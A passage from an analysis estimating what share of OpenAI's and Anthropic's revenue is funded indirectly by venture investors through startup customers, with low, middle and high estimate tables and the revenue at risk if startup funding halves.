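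Token counts are an even poorer measure of revenue. OpenRouter cautions that its token volumes don't translate directly into requests, users or spending. In mid-August 2026, a cheap OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked third on the service by tokens, and Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Revenue per token varies too much for this ranking to show which earned more. In one biology project, Anthropic's agents used 210 million tokens. Those would cost about $140 at Ramp's average price in September, or $4,200 if they were all output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 at list price. Free users and credits also add tokens without adding revenue.

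### A bounded estimate

Until somebody runs these tests, one can only estimate how much of the labs' revenue investors fund through customers:

investor-funded share = (share of revenue from venture-backed customers) × (part of their AI bill not covered by self-funded sales)

The estimate below covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had $27.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that pace. It doesn't count any part of the cost of the service that the labs' own investors may be covering.

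| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses' share of lab revenue | 67% | 67% | 67% | Sourced estimates |
| Venture-backed companies' share of business revenue | 25% | 46% | 67% | High: sourced. Low and middle: partly assumed |
| Part of their AI bill not covered by self-funded sales | 10% | 40% | 80% | Assumed |
| **Investor-funded share of lab revenue** | **2%** | **12%** | **36%** | Calculated |
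| Dollars a year | $1.8bn | $13bn | $39bn | Calculated |

PitchBook puts businesses at 80% of Anthropic's revenue and consumers at 50–60% of OpenAI's. Businesses account for 67% of the two labs' combined revenue when these shares are weighted by third-quarter revenue.

The high case for the venture-backed share uses the Ramp data in full. The top 1% of customers supply 80% of business revenue, and Apollo finds that 80% of those companies are venture-backed. For the remaining customers, the estimate uses Apollo's 13% figure for the median spender. The total is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.13 = 67%, which matches the businesses' share only by coincidence. This calculation treats a share of companies as a share of dollars.

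The middle case applies that 67% to half of business revenue. It assumes that venture-backed companies supply a quarter of the other half, to allow for large companies that Ramp's data covers poorly. The low case assumes that venture-backed companies supply only 40% of the top 1%'s spending, because the established companies in that group have bigger bills. It also lowers the venture-backed share of the other half from a quarter to 15%.

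In the low case, venture-backed customers break even, but a tenth of their sales revenue comes from other companies' investors. In the middle case, that tenth stays the same, but the customers also burn cash equal to a third of their spending. If they pay every bill from the same mix of investor money and sales revenue, investors cover 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/10) = 40% of each bill. In the high case, the customers are mostly young companies with few sales.

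This last input affects the result most. With the other inputs at their middle values, raising it from 10% to 80% raises the investor-funded share from 3% to 25%. Raising the venture-backed share from 25% to 67% raises the investor-funded share only from 7% to 18%. Uncertainty about OpenAI's consumers changes the result by less than one percentage point. The most useful missing evidence is therefore how much venture-backed customers earn. Even a complete and accurate list of who has raised venture capital would still leave a wide range.

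The accounts of well-known AI startups can't narrow that range much. In the middle case, venture-backed customers pay the two labs about $33 billion a year, more than three times the combined sales of the 32 other startups in the count The Decoder summarised. Most of that money must therefore come from investors or companies outside that count.

The high case is possible, but startups would have to spend $39 billion a year of investors' money on two suppliers, equal to 23% of all US venture investment in 2023 or 11% of the 2021 total. They would also have to pay their staff from what was left. Venture totals for 2026 are a poor comparison because so much of the money went to the labs. Anthropic alone raised $95 billion in two rounds in the first half of the year.

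### Compared with published figures

The Reddit post that Mark republished gives Ramp's two 80% figures, which multiply to 64%, more than five times the middle estimate. Most of the difference comes from three corrections. Allowing for large companies, which Ramp's data covers poorly, lowers the venture-backed share of business revenue to 46%. Including consumers lowers it to 31% of all revenue. Counting only the part of venture-backed customers' bills that their own investors or their customers' investors pay for lowers it to 12%.

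Apollo doesn't estimate what share of lab revenue depends on startup funding, but it claims that the biggest startup buyers pay with venture capital. That amounts to assuming that venture capital covers all or nearly all of those buyers' bills.

PitchBook estimates that 15–30% of Anthropic's revenue might come from Amazon and Google, but this doesn't measure how much revenue depends on investor funding. When a bank buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic receives the payment from a shareholder, although the money came from the bank's own earnings. If a startup pays Anthropic directly with its seed money, PitchBook's figure wouldn't include that payment.

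### Revenue at risk if startup funding halves

This calculation starts from all revenue from venture-backed customers, not just the investor-funded part, because when a startup closes, AI providers lose everything it was spending on their services. The calculation covers the first year after funding halves.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venture-backed customers' share of lab revenue | 17% | 31% | 45% | From the estimate above |
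| Part of that from startups that need new money within a year | 25% | 40% | 60% | Assumed |
| Part of those startups' spending at companies that fail to raise it | 50% | 50% | 50% | Assumed |
| Part of those companies' AI bills that the labs lose | 30% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| **Revenue at risk** | **0.6%** | **3%** | **11%** | Calculated |
| Dollars a year | $0.7bn | $3.3bn | $12bn | Calculated |

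A feedback loop with a gain of 0.4 would raise the middle figure to 5% and the high one to 18%.

Even in the high case, the loss without feedback is about $3 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue alone rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, so a lab still growing at that pace could lose these customers and report higher sales. But the table's figures depend on everyone else buying as before, and Yahoo's other advertisers did not keep doing so.
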